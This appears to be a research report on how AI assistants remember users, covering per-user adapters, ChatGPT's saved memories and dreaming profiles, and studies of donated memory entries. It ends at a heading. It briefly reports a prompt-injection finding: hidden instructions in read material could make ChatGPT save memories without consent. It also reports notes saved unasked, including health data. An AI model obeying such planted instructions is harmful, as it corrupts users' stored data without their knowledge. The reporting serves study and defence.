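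Li and colleagues' results show how training in the task can look like personalization. For headlines, retrieval scored 0.147, close to the untrained model's 0.131, and OPPU scored 0.238. Most of OPPU's lead over retrieval comes from teaching the model to write headlines, since an adapter trained on everybody's headlines, with no information about the individual user, scored 0.219. Teaching the model to write like one journalist added only about 0.02.

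In Tan and colleagues' comparison, accuracy averaged over three classification tasks was 58.0 percent with a generated adapter, 57.5 percent with the user's whole history in the context window, 56.8 percent with an OPPU adapter and 56.5 percent with a written profile. The clearest difference was in speed. Reading the whole history took 462 milliseconds per request, while using the generated adapter took 40.

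The fairer comparisons favour trained weights by a few points, on tasks the user has already done many times. LaMP suits trained weights because each user in the benchmark does only one task, such as tagging films, which Tan and colleagues name as a limitation. Someone who asks an assistant about a dinner party and then a rental contract provides much less consistent training data.

### Comparisons on remembering conversations

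PersonaMem comes closer to what people expect of an assistant's memory. It has conversation histories for 20 users, about 32,000 tokens each, and 589 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover facts the user mentioned, how and why a preference changed, and which answer would suit the user in a new situation. Das and colleagues used it with Qwen3-8B to compare their slots with retrieval, with a separate adapter for each user, and with putting the whole history in the context window. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

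| Type of question | Whole history | Retrieval | Adapter | Slots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalling a fact the user shared | 46.6 | 52.7 | 33.6 | 35.6 |
| Following how a preference changed | 73.4 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 66.9 |
| Recalling the reason for a change | 81.8 | 64.9 | 74.7 | 80.8 |
| Recommending something suitable | 41.8 | 41.8 | 30.9 | 45.5 |
| Applying preferences to a new situation | 59.6 | 46.9 | 35.1 | 54.4 |
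| Suggesting new ideas | 6.5 | 20.4 | 17.2 | 3.2 |
| All questions | 53.3 | 44.5 | 44.3 | 48.2 |

Retrieval was best at single facts, such as a dog's name. The slots did better when the answer depended on several conversations, such as a taste for jazz that faded over a year, because retrieval may return only some of the relevant passages. When the task was to suggest new ideas, the slots got only 3 of 93 answers right, and Das and colleagues don't explain why. Using the whole history gave the best overall score, but it scored lower than the slots when histories grew to about 128,000 tokens.

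The order changed on LoCoMo, a benchmark that concentrates on facts. It has 1,540 questions about what two people said in long dialogues over many sessions. The model answers in its own words, and another model checks the answers. Qwen3-8B got 71.1 percent right with the whole dialogue in its context window and 51.4 percent with retrieval. The slots reached 33.3 percent and the adapters 33.1 percent. On questions about when something happened, the slots got only 10.9 percent right.

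Das and colleagues conclude that their method memorizes facts poorly, and suggest pairing it with an explicit store when an application needs exact recall. That would bring back the text notes that such methods are meant to replace, although the notes could be much shorter.

### What an adapter learns from one person's reading

The benchmarks measure whether personalization improves the answers. *From Retrieval to Weights* (Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an adapter trained on one person's reading makes a model answer like that person. Participants shared their Google search histories, and the researchers downloaded the pages listed there. For each of 150 participants, they trained one adapter for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on the pages that person had visited. The participants had also answered 36 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions.

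The model answered the same 36 questions in four conditions, with and without the participant's adapter, and in each case with and without five passages retrieved from the pages the participant had visited.

A participant's own adapter made each token on pages held back from training about 46 percent more probable on average. It also made the tokens on other participants' pages about 31 percent more probable. Most of what the adapter had learned therefore applied to German web pages in general, and a smaller part was specific to one person's reading.

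None of this made the model answer more like the participant. Its highest-scoring option matched the participant's choice on 33.7 percent of the questions without the adapter and 32.9 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A simpler scoring method showed a five-point rise in agreement, but only because it favoured options with certain generic wordings. The adapter made correct options more probable when the participant had chosen them, and made the participant's mistaken choices less probable. Retrieved passages added almost nothing, with or without the adapter.

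A person's browsing history shows what was on the screen, and people forget most of it or never take it in. The adapter was trained on all of it, so it may contain knowledge that the user lacks. The experiment is a hard test, since the questions were unrelated to the participants' interests and the model performed worse than nearly all the participants. It still gives a reason to be cautious about inferring a user's tastes from an adapter. Someone who can't stand jazz may have read several articles about it to win an argument, and training on those pages would make jazz more prominent in the model.

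Two other papers describe problems that arise when an adapter contains facts about a user. According to *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026), adapters capture a user's style well, but confidently invent details to fill gaps in the user's history. For example, the model may say that a user has a dog when the user has never mentioned one. *User as Engram* (2026) reports that the model can repeat the facts it was trained on but does not readily reason with them. It also reports that the adapter affects text unrelated to the user, because its correction is part of every computation. For example, a user's views on music could affect the wording of a work email.

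An adapter seems to have little effect on general ability, at least in the one test that Das and colleagues ran. With an adapter, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 92.3 to 90.7 percent on a set of school mathematics problems and from 68.5 to 67.4 percent on a set of exam questions.

### Correcting, inspecting and deleting

If the host comes to like jazz, someone has to change the adapter or the vector. Cao and colleagues simulated such updates by feeding in a user's later history in five batches and retraining only that user's soft prompt. The model's titles for scholarly papers improved steadily because each author had a long record. Its film tags improved less because each batch contained only a few examples, and a single message saying "I've come round to jazz" would be an even smaller batch.

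A provider can easily delete a user's adapter or vector by removing the file that holds it, which leaves the shared model unchanged. If the system also keeps records of the user's history, as TAP-PER does, the provider has to delete those too. It is harder to remove what a hypernetwork or a bank of shared corrections has learned from the people in its training set, and deleting one person's adapter doesn't undo that learning.

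Deleting one fact from an adapter is difficult because a single training example can change every number in it, and no single number stands for that fact. The provider could remove the example from the user's history and retrain the adapter, but only if it has kept the history. Deletion is quicker with a hypernetwork because the provider can correct the user's text profile and generate a new adapter from it in less than a second, although the user is then editing the text rather than the adapter.

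Cao and colleagues write that users should be able to inspect, update and delete their representations, but the numbers in a soft prompt mean nothing to a user who looks at them. Das and colleagues describe their slots as interpretable, citing as evidence that the slots of 20 users form separate clusters on a two-dimensional map. They also had a language model compare four of the users in pairs, and the user whose slots lay farthest from the rest got the lowest similarity scores. This suggests that the slots differ meaningfully from person to person, but a user still can't find out whether the system has recorded a dislike of jazz except by asking for music and seeing what it chooses.

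Tan and colleagues warn that an attacker who obtained a user's adapter might be able to infer sensitive information about that user from it.

### When the provider replaces the model

Providers release new models several times a year, and an adapter fits only the model it was trained with. The product $BA$ is a correction to one particular matrix $W_0$. The corresponding matrix in a new model may have a different size, and even if it doesn't, its directions will mean something else. The provider therefore has to retrain every adapter from the users' histories. At the speeds Tan and colleagues measured, this would take one machine about 650 years for a billion users. Generating the adapters with a hypernetwork would take 18 years, after retraining the hypernetwork for the new model. Providers can split the work among many machines, but text profiles require no retraining, because the new model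 can read them unchanged.

User vectors may transfer to a new model better than per-user adapters do. Cho and Cheong trained their vectors with the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 and then tried them on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. They kept the vectors unchanged and trained only a new version of the small network that turns a vector into a soft prompt. They call this network an adapter, but all users of a model share it, so training one new network could in principle move every user to the new model at once.

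Llama's answers reflected some of each person's personality. For 120 people with known Myers-Briggs types, the answers scored 0.592 with the person's own vector and 0.492 with someone else's. With Qwen, the score had been above 0.75. The gain over a stranger's vector is statistically significant, but given the margin of error, it could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.2. The stranger's vector did better on the contrast between extraverts and introverts. Cho and Cheong suggest that training a single vector with several models together might make it less dependent on any one of them, but they leave this for later work.

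### Use in real assistants

Researchers at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Samsung, among others, have worked on these methods. Their papers so far report tests on benchmarks and do not describe a general-purpose assistant that keeps separate weights or vectors for each user. Augenstein and colleagues at Google are the most explicit about a product. They chose LoRA partly because Android's built-in AI service already supports such adapters, and they explain how the training could protect people's data. They present the design as research that needs further work on privacy before production.

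The documented way that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini keep information about a user is still stored text, though a company could be keeping user vectors without announcing it. Cao and colleagues took the idea from recommendation systems, which have long represented each customer by a learned list of numbers. A service that recommends songs could use such a list to keep jazz off the host's playlist.

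## ChatGPT's stored profile of each user

ChatGPT stores text about each user under the user's account and places it in the context window of later conversations. In April 2024, OpenAI launched saved memories, a list of short notes. In April 2025, it added a process it calls dreaming, which reads a user's past chats in the background and writes a description of the user. Since June 2026, a more capable version of dreaming has been replacing the list.

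The three systems differ in who writes the text and when, and in how much of it the user can see.

### Saved memories

According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself. If a parent mentioned a toddler who loves jellyfish and later asked for help with a birthday card, ChatGPT might suggest a jellyfish in a party hat. OpenAI tried to keep ChatGPT from noting sensitive details, such as health problems, unless the user explicitly asked.

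ChatGPT wrote these notes during the conversation, and the language model decided what to keep unless the user told it to save something. OpenAI admits in *Dreaming*, the post that introduced the 2026 system, that the model needed strong cues, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July." The dinner host who adds "I can't stand jazz" to a question about party music gives no such cue, so the remark could easily go unrecorded. The entries that users have donated to researchers are better evidence of what ChatGPT saved unprompted.

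The notes reached later conversations through the system prompt, the text that a product places before the user's first message. In *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a May 2025 post on the blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes finding them listed there with dates under the heading "Model Set Context". A note about ice cream was therefore in the context window even when the user was asking about tax.

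The language model added entries to the list by calling a tool named bio. Rehberger reports that an attacker could trigger this tool without the user's consent by hiding instructions in material that ChatGPT reads.

A saved memory stayed on the list until the user deleted it, even if the user had deleted the chat it came from. Old memories accumulated and began to conflict. Thurrott's *OpenAI is Improving How ChatGPT’s Memory Works* quotes OpenAI's example of a user with one memory about training for a marathon and another about a sprained ankle. A model that reads both has to infer from the dates alone which one still matters.

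### Chat history and the first version of dreaming

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI gave paying users a second kind of memory, which drew on all their past conversations and worked alongside the saved list. Free users got a lighter version in June, with only short-term continuity.

This was the first version of dreaming. The process runs in the background and combines information from many conversations, so the user doesn't have to ask ChatGPT to remember anything. OpenAI's help page on the two settings, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, gives the example of someone who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Details from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what is helpful to remember, according to the same page.

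The help page says only that relevant information "may be added" to new conversations. To find out what ChatGPT was adding in 2025, Rehberger asked it to print its own system prompt. Below the saved memories he found five more sections:

- *Assistant Response Preferences* described how he liked his answers, for example in structured formats such as XML. His main account had 15 entries.
- *Notable Past Conversation Topic Highlights* summarized subjects he had discussed since late 2023, in 8 entries.
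- *Helpful User Insights* contained 14 facts, including his first name, his home city of Seattle and the name of his blog.
- *Recent Conversation Content* covered about 40 of his latest chats. Each entry had a time, a title of a few words and every message he had typed, but none of ChatGPT's replies.
- *User Interaction Metadata* had up to 17 items about his account and device, such as his subscription, browser, screen size and average message length.

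In this system, the host's own words about jazz would be in the context window on Friday, because Monday's chat would be among the latest 40. If the host started five chats a day, Monday's chat would drop out after eight days. After that, the dislike could affect an answer only if the background process had written it into one of the other sections. That could take a while, since in a second account, which Rehberger had hardly used until three or four weeks earlier, the insights section contained only "Nothing yet."

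Rehberger had expected ChatGPT to search old conversations. He asked three times about specific one-off chats from about a year before, and each time ChatGPT had no information about them. He concluded that it couldn't search his history and was inserting a ready-made profile instead. The software developer Simon Willison had also guessed that ChatGPT was searching, but Rehberger's findings changed his mind. In September 2025 Willison again described ChatGPT as automatically including details of previous conversations at the start of every new one.

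A model's printout of its system prompt is not a reliable copy. Rehberger noticed that items from the lower sections sometimes appeared under the saved memories, and one printout mentioned three "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. He checked his findings on two accounts and thought they were close to accurate. Willison got the same headings, but this is weak evidence because his prompt already named them. The contents of his printout are stronger evidence, because the model was unlikely to produce the software version on his phone by chance. However, one entry contained an impossible figure, listing him as active on two days out of the last one.

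### What the profile did to Willison's dog

Willison published long extracts from his profile in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (2025). The profile listed his location as Half Moon Bay, California, and described him as an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans. It also covered his work with databases, his experiments with prickly pear syrup and his estimates of the energy that AI uses. Some entries described his habits, such as asking for recalculations and alternative sources. Another rated 30 of his last 121 messages as good interaction quality and 9 as bad.

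He had first noticed the new memory when he gave ChatGPT a photo of his dog Cleo sitting on gravel and asked it to dress her in a pelican costume. The new picture had a large "Half Moon Bay" sign in the background. When he asked why, ChatGPT answered that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before.

That explanation is weak evidence by itself, since a language model composes such explanations afterwards and may be wrong about what influenced its output. But the town's name was in the profile and not in the request, and a dog on gravel would be unlikely to suggest it. The profile also spoiled one of Willison's experiments. He had asked a model to work out where a photo of his neighbourhood was taken, but had to start again when he realized it could infer from earlier chats that he was in Half Moon Bay.

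Willison objected mainly to his lack of control over the new profile. He could browse his saved memories and delete any he didn't want, but he couldn't edit the profile, and he could see it only by getting the model to print it. He conceded that its contents were well chosen. He had worried that one silly chat with a Russian walrus would affect all his later conversations, but the profile mentioned the walrus only briefly.

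### Dreaming as the main memory

Until 2026, dreaming only supplemented the saved list, and OpenAI writes that it was never sufficient by itself. Dreaming V3, which OpenAI released on 4 June 2026, is meant to be sufficient without the list. Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States received it first. OpenAI had cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth of what it had been, which made it practical to offer them the system too.

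The background process still selects what to write, and it revises the text as users have new conversations. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of a list of separate facts. Users can correct or add to the profile, and they can switch back to the old list where that option is available.

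The way the profile enters a new conversation has probably changed as well. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT decides which information is relevant to a response and looks for context only when that is likely to improve the answer. Besides past chats, it can draw on the user's files and on connected apps such as Gmail. This sounds more like retrieval than the fixed block of text that Rehberger found, but OpenAI doesn't explain there how much of the profile goes into every conversation and how much ChatGPT looks up.

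Memory can also affect an answer indirectly, through web searches. ChatGPT may use a stored location or diet when it words a search query, so a vegetarian's request for a restaurant could return different results before the model starts its reply.

### A trip to Singapore

OpenAI's main example of the new system is a trip. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT in May 2026 about a visit to Singapore in July, and ChatGPT saves a note that the user is going there in July. In August the note is unchanged, and the model may infer from the current date that the trip is over, or it may take the note to mean next July. A note saved during the trip, such as "I'm in Singapore", is worse because nothing in it indicates when it stops being true.

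OpenAI illustrates the problem of stale memory with a user at home in California who wants takeaway food still available that night. If its memory is out of date, ChatGPT says it is 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends McDonald's delivery there. With an up-to-date memory, it starts from the user's home area and suggests a tavern open until 9:30.

Dreaming prevents this by rewriting the note. Once the trip has ended, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Because the new sentence includes the year as well as the past tense, it will still be true in 2028. The language model itself hasn't changed, but in August it receives the updated note and no longer has to reason about dates while answering a question about dinner.

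The rewriting depends on a guess that the trip happened, though. If the user cancelled it and never said so, a process that relied only on the date would replace a correct note about the plan with a record of a visit that never took place.

The same trip shows how a profile can add personal detail to a short request. The user asks for help planning a few free days after a work trip in July. ChatGPT uses earlier chats to build the plan around wildlife photography. It recommends a bird park and a night safari, steers the user away from crowded food centres and warns that the hotel must have strong air conditioning. Without memory, it suggests the usual sights.

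### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI compared the three systems on three kinds of prompt. One kind tested recall, using prompts that the model can answer well only if it has a fact about the user. In OpenAI's example, a diver asks what to buy for automatic flash control with "my underwater photography setup", and the answer must fit the camera and flashes the diver has described before.

Preferences include instructions, such as "don't bring up Stan again", and personal constraints, such as being vegetarian. They also include facts that imply a preference. For example, someone who lives near San Francisco presumably wants local suggestions. To test whether ChatGPT applies a preference, OpenAI might have a vegetarian user ask for meal ideas and check whether the suggestions are vegetarian.

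For the remaining prompts, the right answer changes over time, as with the takeaway. The table gives the percentage of successful answers that The Decoder and razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background* reported. Neither source gives a 2024 score for staying current.

| What OpenAI tested | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first dreaming | 2026: Dreaming V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
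| Recalling facts | 41.5 | 67.9 | 82.8 |
| Following preferences | 31.4 | 55.3 | 71.3 |
| Staying current | – | 52.2 | 75.1 |

The score for staying current rose the most between 2025 and 2026, by 23 points. Scores for recall and preferences rose more with the first version of dreaming than with the 2026 redesign, though the redesign's gains of 15 and 16 points were also large. For these two measures, introducing a process that reads the chats seems to have mattered more than improving it.

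The scores measure the whole process, from what a user says in one conversation to how ChatGPT answers in a later one. If a user dislikes jazz, for example, the system has to record the dislike, keep it, put it into the new conversation and act on it. The 17 percent of recall prompts that still fail could fail at any of these steps. For preferences, the failure rate is 29 percent, so a vegetarian user can't yet rely on ChatGPT to leave out meat.

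OpenAI's three aims also mostly favor using what ChatGPT has stored. Apart from instructions like the one about Stan, they don't cover cases where ChatGPT shouldn't have used a stored fact, as with the sign behind Willison's dog, or where a profile makes it more likely to flatter the user.

### What the user can see and change

The saved-memory list contained the stored text itself, so if it had an entry about jazz, the user could read the exact words that ChatGPT would read, and delete them. The new memory page contains a summary of what the background process has written. OpenAI warns that the summary is high-level and may leave out details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary. ChatGPT may therefore have a record about jazz even if the page doesn't mention it.

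This is still more than users had in 2025, when ChatGPT wrote a profile but gave them no page for it. They can now type a correction or highlight a passage to correct it. ChatGPT may also list sources below an answer, such as a past chat or an email, though the list may not include everything that shaped the answer.

The "Don't mention this again" option on the page makes ChatGPT refer to a piece of information less often, but does not delete the chat, file or email it came from.

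Deletion takes more work because the same fact can be stored in several places. To remove a saved memory completely, the user has to delete both the memory and the chat where it first came up. The fact may also appear in the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. If the host deletes only the line about jazz, the remark stays in Monday's chat, where the background process could presumably find it again. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging.

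In 2025, Willison recommended archiving a silly conversation to keep it out of the profile. This may no longer work, because OpenAI now says users need to remove information from archived chats too. A project is probably a better way to separate interests. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced memory that stays within one project, which Willison had asked for.

Turning memory off stops ChatGPT from using it to personalize answers but doesn't delete past chats. If the user turns memory back on, ChatGPT may build new memories from those chats. Some accounts have a separate setting for chat history. When the user turns that setting off, OpenAI schedules the information it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days. Turning memory off also doesn't prevent what OpenAI calls limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations.

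Temporary chats never create or update memories. When OpenAI introduced temporary chats, they couldn't use memories either. Now the user chooses before starting a temporary chat whether it can use memories, and can't change this afterwards. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary one, and ChatGPT may use it later. Locked chats, which OpenAI added in October 2026, can use the regular memory, but messages typed in them don't affect other conversations while the lock is on.

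### One account, one profile

The details in a ChatGPT profile can be far more specific than the readings researchers get from activations. Very few people in Half Moon Bay, for example, write database software and make jokes about pelicans. But the system selects the profile by login, not by recognizing Willison from those details, and it inserts the text for whoever is typing.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, since 30 October 2026 users of its phone apps have been able to stay signed in to two accounts and switch between them, and each account keeps its own memory. A person who uses one account for work and another at home therefore has two profiles, and a dislike of jazz may be recorded in only one of them. A couple who share an account have a single profile, which the background process has to build from conflicting statements if one of them loves jazz and the other hates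 it.

OpenAI's servers store the profile between conversations, and the language model processes it as new text in each one. GPT-6, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in October 2026, could therefore use the existing profiles unchanged.

Users can check whether a profile changes the answers by asking the same question in several temporary chats that use memory and in several unpersonalized ones. Unpersonalized chats also leave out custom instructions, the standing directions that a user writes for ChatGPT, so users who have any would have to remove them before comparing.

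## What donated ChatGPT memories contained

Willison published the profile ChatGPT had written about him, but few users publish theirs. To study ChatGPT's memories of other users, researchers have relied on the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The copy OpenAI provides contains the user's conversations and, until at least February 2026, also contained the notes ChatGPT had added to its list of saved memories.

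For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected such copies from 300 people between July 2025 and January 2026. They recruited on Prolific, where people take part in studies for pay, and accepted only users with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Participants requested their data from OpenAI, uploaded it to the researchers' site and received $5 for the conversations. The researchers did not collect the file with the user's name, email address and phone number.

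*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the saved memories of 80 of these people, most of them from Europe or the United States.

### Notes that nobody asked for

The exported conversations include a record of each time ChatGPT called the bio tool to save a note. Dash and colleagues searched for the tool's confirmation, "model set context updated", and traced each one back to the call, which contained the note's text, and to the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 notes in 1,058 conversations, from 65 of the 80 people.

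The team then searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 messages, or 4 percent, contained such a request, so ChatGPT had written the other 96 percent of the entries without being asked. The search terms listed in the paper are English, and many participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports nearly the same result from a search that used English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu terms and allowed for typing errors. In its data from India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan, ChatGPT had written 95 percent of the entries without being asked.

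OpenAI has described the old system as dependent on strong cues, but those cues evidently didn't have to be instructions. Only about 9 percent of the 22,971 user messages in the 1,058 conversations led to a memory entry.

### Sensitive, psychological or mundane

To find out how much of this was sensitive, Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o check each entry against the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data, such as a name or a fact about someone's finances, in 28 percent of the entries. In 7 percent, it found data from the law's specially protected categories, which include health, religion and sexual orientation. Most of those entries concerned health. Thirty-five percent of the participants had at least one entry about their health, although OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to save health information unless asked.

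The 28 percent figure counts only entries whose wording reveals personal information. The legal definition is wider and covers any information relating to an identifiable person, so even a note about jazz arguably qualifies once ChatGPT stores it in someone's account. The labels are also uncertain. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries themselves, they agreed with each other 88 percent of the time and with GPT-4o only 74 percent of the time.

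The study also reports psychological information in 52 percent of the entries. GPT-4o labeled entries for emotions, desires, intentions, perceptions, knowledge, beliefs and non-literal language. These categories come from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. Some of the psychological entries are intimate, such as one about a fear of failure in career decisions. But 73 percent of them contained a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, such as "User prefers work-life balance." A note that a user compared their hair to a basket of bananas also counts as psychological information, because the comparison is a metaphor.

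In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Kiran Garimella analysed a larger collection of 12,112 entries from 766 people and described most as mundane. About 65 percent contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit, such as "User is learning Python". GPT-5 assigned the labels, and nobody asked the users whether they found their entries mundane.

The two studies disagree less than their main findings suggest. They classify some entries differently. For example, a wish for concise answers counts as a desire in Dash and colleagues' scheme but as mundane in Garimella's. The results are close where the labels mean much the same thing, as with names. Garimella found names in 14.6 percent of entries. Dash and colleagues give 41 percent, apparently as a share of the entries with personal data, which would be between 11 and 12 percent of all entries.

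Zaman and Hoque's data also included 766 people with saved memories, apparently the same donors as Garimella's, so comparing the two studies helps separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the sample.

| | Dash and colleagues | Garimella | Zaman and Hoque |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with entries | 65 | 766 | 766 |
| Entries | 2,050 | 12,112 | 7,051 |
| Requested by the user | 4% | 0.6% | 4.6% |
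| Concerning health | about 4% | 0.2% (medical records only) | 41% |

The wide range for health comes mainly from differing definitions. Zaman and Hoque's health label included a user's age, gender or occupation when it was background to a health question, and such details made up 62 percent of their health entries. Diet, exercise and similar habits made up another 17 percent. Without these two groups, health's share of all entries falls from 41 to 8.5 percent. The labels are also inconsistent. The model gave 82 percent of all entries the lowest risk score, which was meant for text without personal health data, so at least 1,600 entries must have received both that score and a health label.

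Differences between the samples also matter. Dash and colleagues' participants had an average of 32 entries each and Garimella's had 16, probably in part because the Prolific study accepted only regular users. Someone with more entries is more likely to have at least one that is sensitive. It is unclear how much the participants' countries matter, because nobody has applied the same set of labels to both collections.

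Most of the entries were mundane, but Garimella classed 84, or 0.7 percent, as highly sensitive, a category that included addiction, domestic violence and immigration status. One entry contained a student's database password, and another listed psychiatric drugs with their doses. More than a quarter of the users had entries with identifying details about someone else, such as a child's name or a former partner's behaviour.

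Entries that are harmless on their own, such as a home city, an employer and a spouse's first name, can also identify a person when combined. Among 577 people with at least three entries, GPT-5 rated the risk of identification as medium for 83 percent and high for 2.3 percent. The analysis took a few hours and cost less than $10, and Garimella calls it a first pass that needs more checking.

### Attribution Shield

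Dash and colleagues propose a tool, Attribution Shield, to warn users before ChatGPT stores something sensitive. It would predict the note ChatGPT might write from a message, point out the personal data and suggest a less revealing way to ask. In the team's example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

The researchers built versions of the tool from three open models, either by training a model on examples from five participants or by putting ten examples in its context window. For English speakers, the best model's predicted notes scored about 0.7 for similarity in meaning to ChatGPT's real notes, where 1 is a perfect match.

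The researchers tested the rewording on about 36 messages that had each led to a saved memory. GPT-4o compared each original with its rewritten version and chose the one that revealed less about the user. It chose the rewritten version in 94 percent of cases when the trained model did the rewording, and in every case when the rewording was done with examples in the prompt. The researchers also judged that ChatGPT's answers remained useful for 87 percent of the messages rewritten by the trained model and 91 percent of those rewritten using examples.

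This is decent evidence that the new wording is less personal, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT would store less, because the comparison used only the text of the messages and not an account with memory switched on. A system that reads many chats together might also infer something about a user who asks about quitting cannabis every week. The tool also has a drawback for users who like being remembered. If a host asks an impersonal question about dinner music without mentioning that they dislike jazz, ChatGPT can't save that preference.

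### How closely the notes follow the conversation

Dash and colleagues report that 84 percent of memories are directly grounded in what the user said. The figure comes from counting words. For an entry $m$ and a text $C$, the measure is

$$E(m, C) = \frac{\text{number of words in } m \text{ that also occur in } C}{\text{number of words in } m}$$

The average was 47 percent when $C$ was only the message that triggered the entry. It rose to 63 percent with the user's earlier messages from the same conversation and to 70 percent with the notes ChatGPT had already written in that conversation. Adding the notes from all the user's past conversations raised it to 84 percent.

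So 84 percent is an average share of words, and the remaining 16 percent doesn't represent the share of entries that were unfounded. The last two steps also compare ChatGPT's notes with other notes by ChatGPT, which often start with "User" and use the same phrases. A note can also share many words with a message and still get its meaning wrong. If a user writes "I love opera but I can't stand jazz", the correct note "User dislikes jazz" shares one of its three words with the message, while the false note "User can't stand opera" shares three of its four.

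A second test is more informative about whole entries. GPT-4o read each one beside the user's messages and ChatGPT's earlier notes, and rated how well they supported it:

- 77 percent of the entries restated or paraphrased something in that text.
- 14 percent were reasonable inferences. When a user asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, ChatGPT noted a wish to improve energy levels through diet.
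- 5 percent had weak support. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana."
- 4 percent had no support or contradicted the text.

Some entries in the last group may still be correct. One user had asked for a cover letter and uploaded a file, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. GPT-4o rated the entry as unsupported because the name wasn't in the messages and the researchers had not given it the file. GPT-4o could also rate a wrong entry as supported, because an earlier mistake by ChatGPT could count as support for it. Two researchers checked 50 entries and agreed with the ratings about 94 percent of the time.

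### True of the conversation and true of the person

None of these tests involved asking the users whether the notes were true. A note can repeat a message exactly and still be wrong about the user, who may have been joking, asking on a friend's behalf or describing a character in a story. Someone else may also have been using the account.

A true statement can become false when ChatGPT saves it without its context. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT recorded temporary symptoms as lasting traits. One entry they cite, with details altered for privacy, describes a persistent dry cough and an evening fever in the present tense, although the user has presumably recovered.

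*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) produced the same effect in an experiment with five language models. In a chat about an unrelated topic, such as a dinner menu or setting up a television, a simulated user mentioned getting anxious and being hopeless with numbers and forms. Each model then wrote memory notes. Three models recorded the remark every time, and the other two did so 99 and 78 percent of the time. GPT-6 Luna wrote, "The user gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult". This is close to what the user said, but it turns a passing complaint into a general description of the user. Because the models followed a generic instruction rather than using ChatGPT's memory system, the experiment is evidence about how models summarize people, but it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT makes this mistake.

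A model of what the user wants would have to rank options the user has never mentioned, and even accurate notes don't provide that ranking. For example, "User dislikes jazz" doesn't settle whether the user would accept bossa nova, or would put up with jazz when hosting a party because the guest of honour loves it. When two notes conflict, the assistant can't tell from them which matters more. It has to fill these gaps with what it knows about people in general.

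Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Memory and Workflow Effects in Predicting Individual Answers*, tested how well a model can predict a person's answers from a short record of their earlier remarks. They used interviews in which an AI system had asked 188 people about products. One model read the first part of each interview and wrote a memory of about 110 words with the concrete facts the person had mentioned. Another model used this memory to predict the person's answers to later questions. A third scored the predictions from 0 to 1. A score of one third means that the prediction had the right general direction but its main content was missing or different.

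The average score was 0.264. A description of the person's traits scored slightly lower, at 0.248. In a repeat of the test, the person's own words from the first part, which were about three times as long as the memory, scored about 0.025 higher than the memory. In a further test on 500 other people, a selection of their own sentences scored 0.013 higher than a written memory of the same length.

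The scores were low partly because the task was hard, since even the full text helped only a little. The study also didn't measure how consistently people answer the same question twice, and no human checked the scores. Still, a compact list of true facts was a poor guide to what these people would say next, and rewriting their words as notes lost some of the little predictive information they contained.

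### An audit after the change of system

All the donated entries predate June 2026, when OpenAI began replacing the list with the profile that dreaming writes. Repeating the studies would be difficult because, according to Zaman and Hoque, the current data export no longer seems to contain memory entries.

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) used invented users instead. The researchers tested free accounts on ChatGPT and four other assistants in June and July 2026. OpenAI was still introducing the new system then, so the ChatGPT accounts could have had either the old system or the new one. The researchers gave each of two invented users 83 personal details, unusual enough that a model would be unlikely to guess them. The users revealed these details in about 13 ordinary-looking conversations and never asked the assistant to remember anything.

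The researchers then deleted the chats but left the stored memory in place. They looked at the memory page, asked ChatGPT "What do you remember about me?" and then asked about each detail separately. They counted a detail as stored if it appeared at least once. ChatGPT had stored 67 of the 83 details, or 81 percent, including every financial detail and 91 percent of the health details. The memory page showed 33 of them, and ChatGPT mentioned 26 in response to the general question.

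Real users rarely reveal so much about themselves in 13 conversations, so the 81 percent is not an estimate for them. ChatGPT also often failed to produce what it had stored, giving the correct detail in only 35 percent of its replies to the specific questions. But the gap between 67 and 33 matters to anyone checking their own profile. OpenAI recommends reviewing memory settings because sensitive information can appear there, and in this test the page left out half of what ChatGPT could repeat.

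## Claude's memory entries and the transfer of profiles between assistants

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, also stores text about its users and writes most of it during the conversation. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two ways information reaches later conversations. Claude saves entries about the user, sorted by topic, and it can search the user's past chats.

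### Entries and searches

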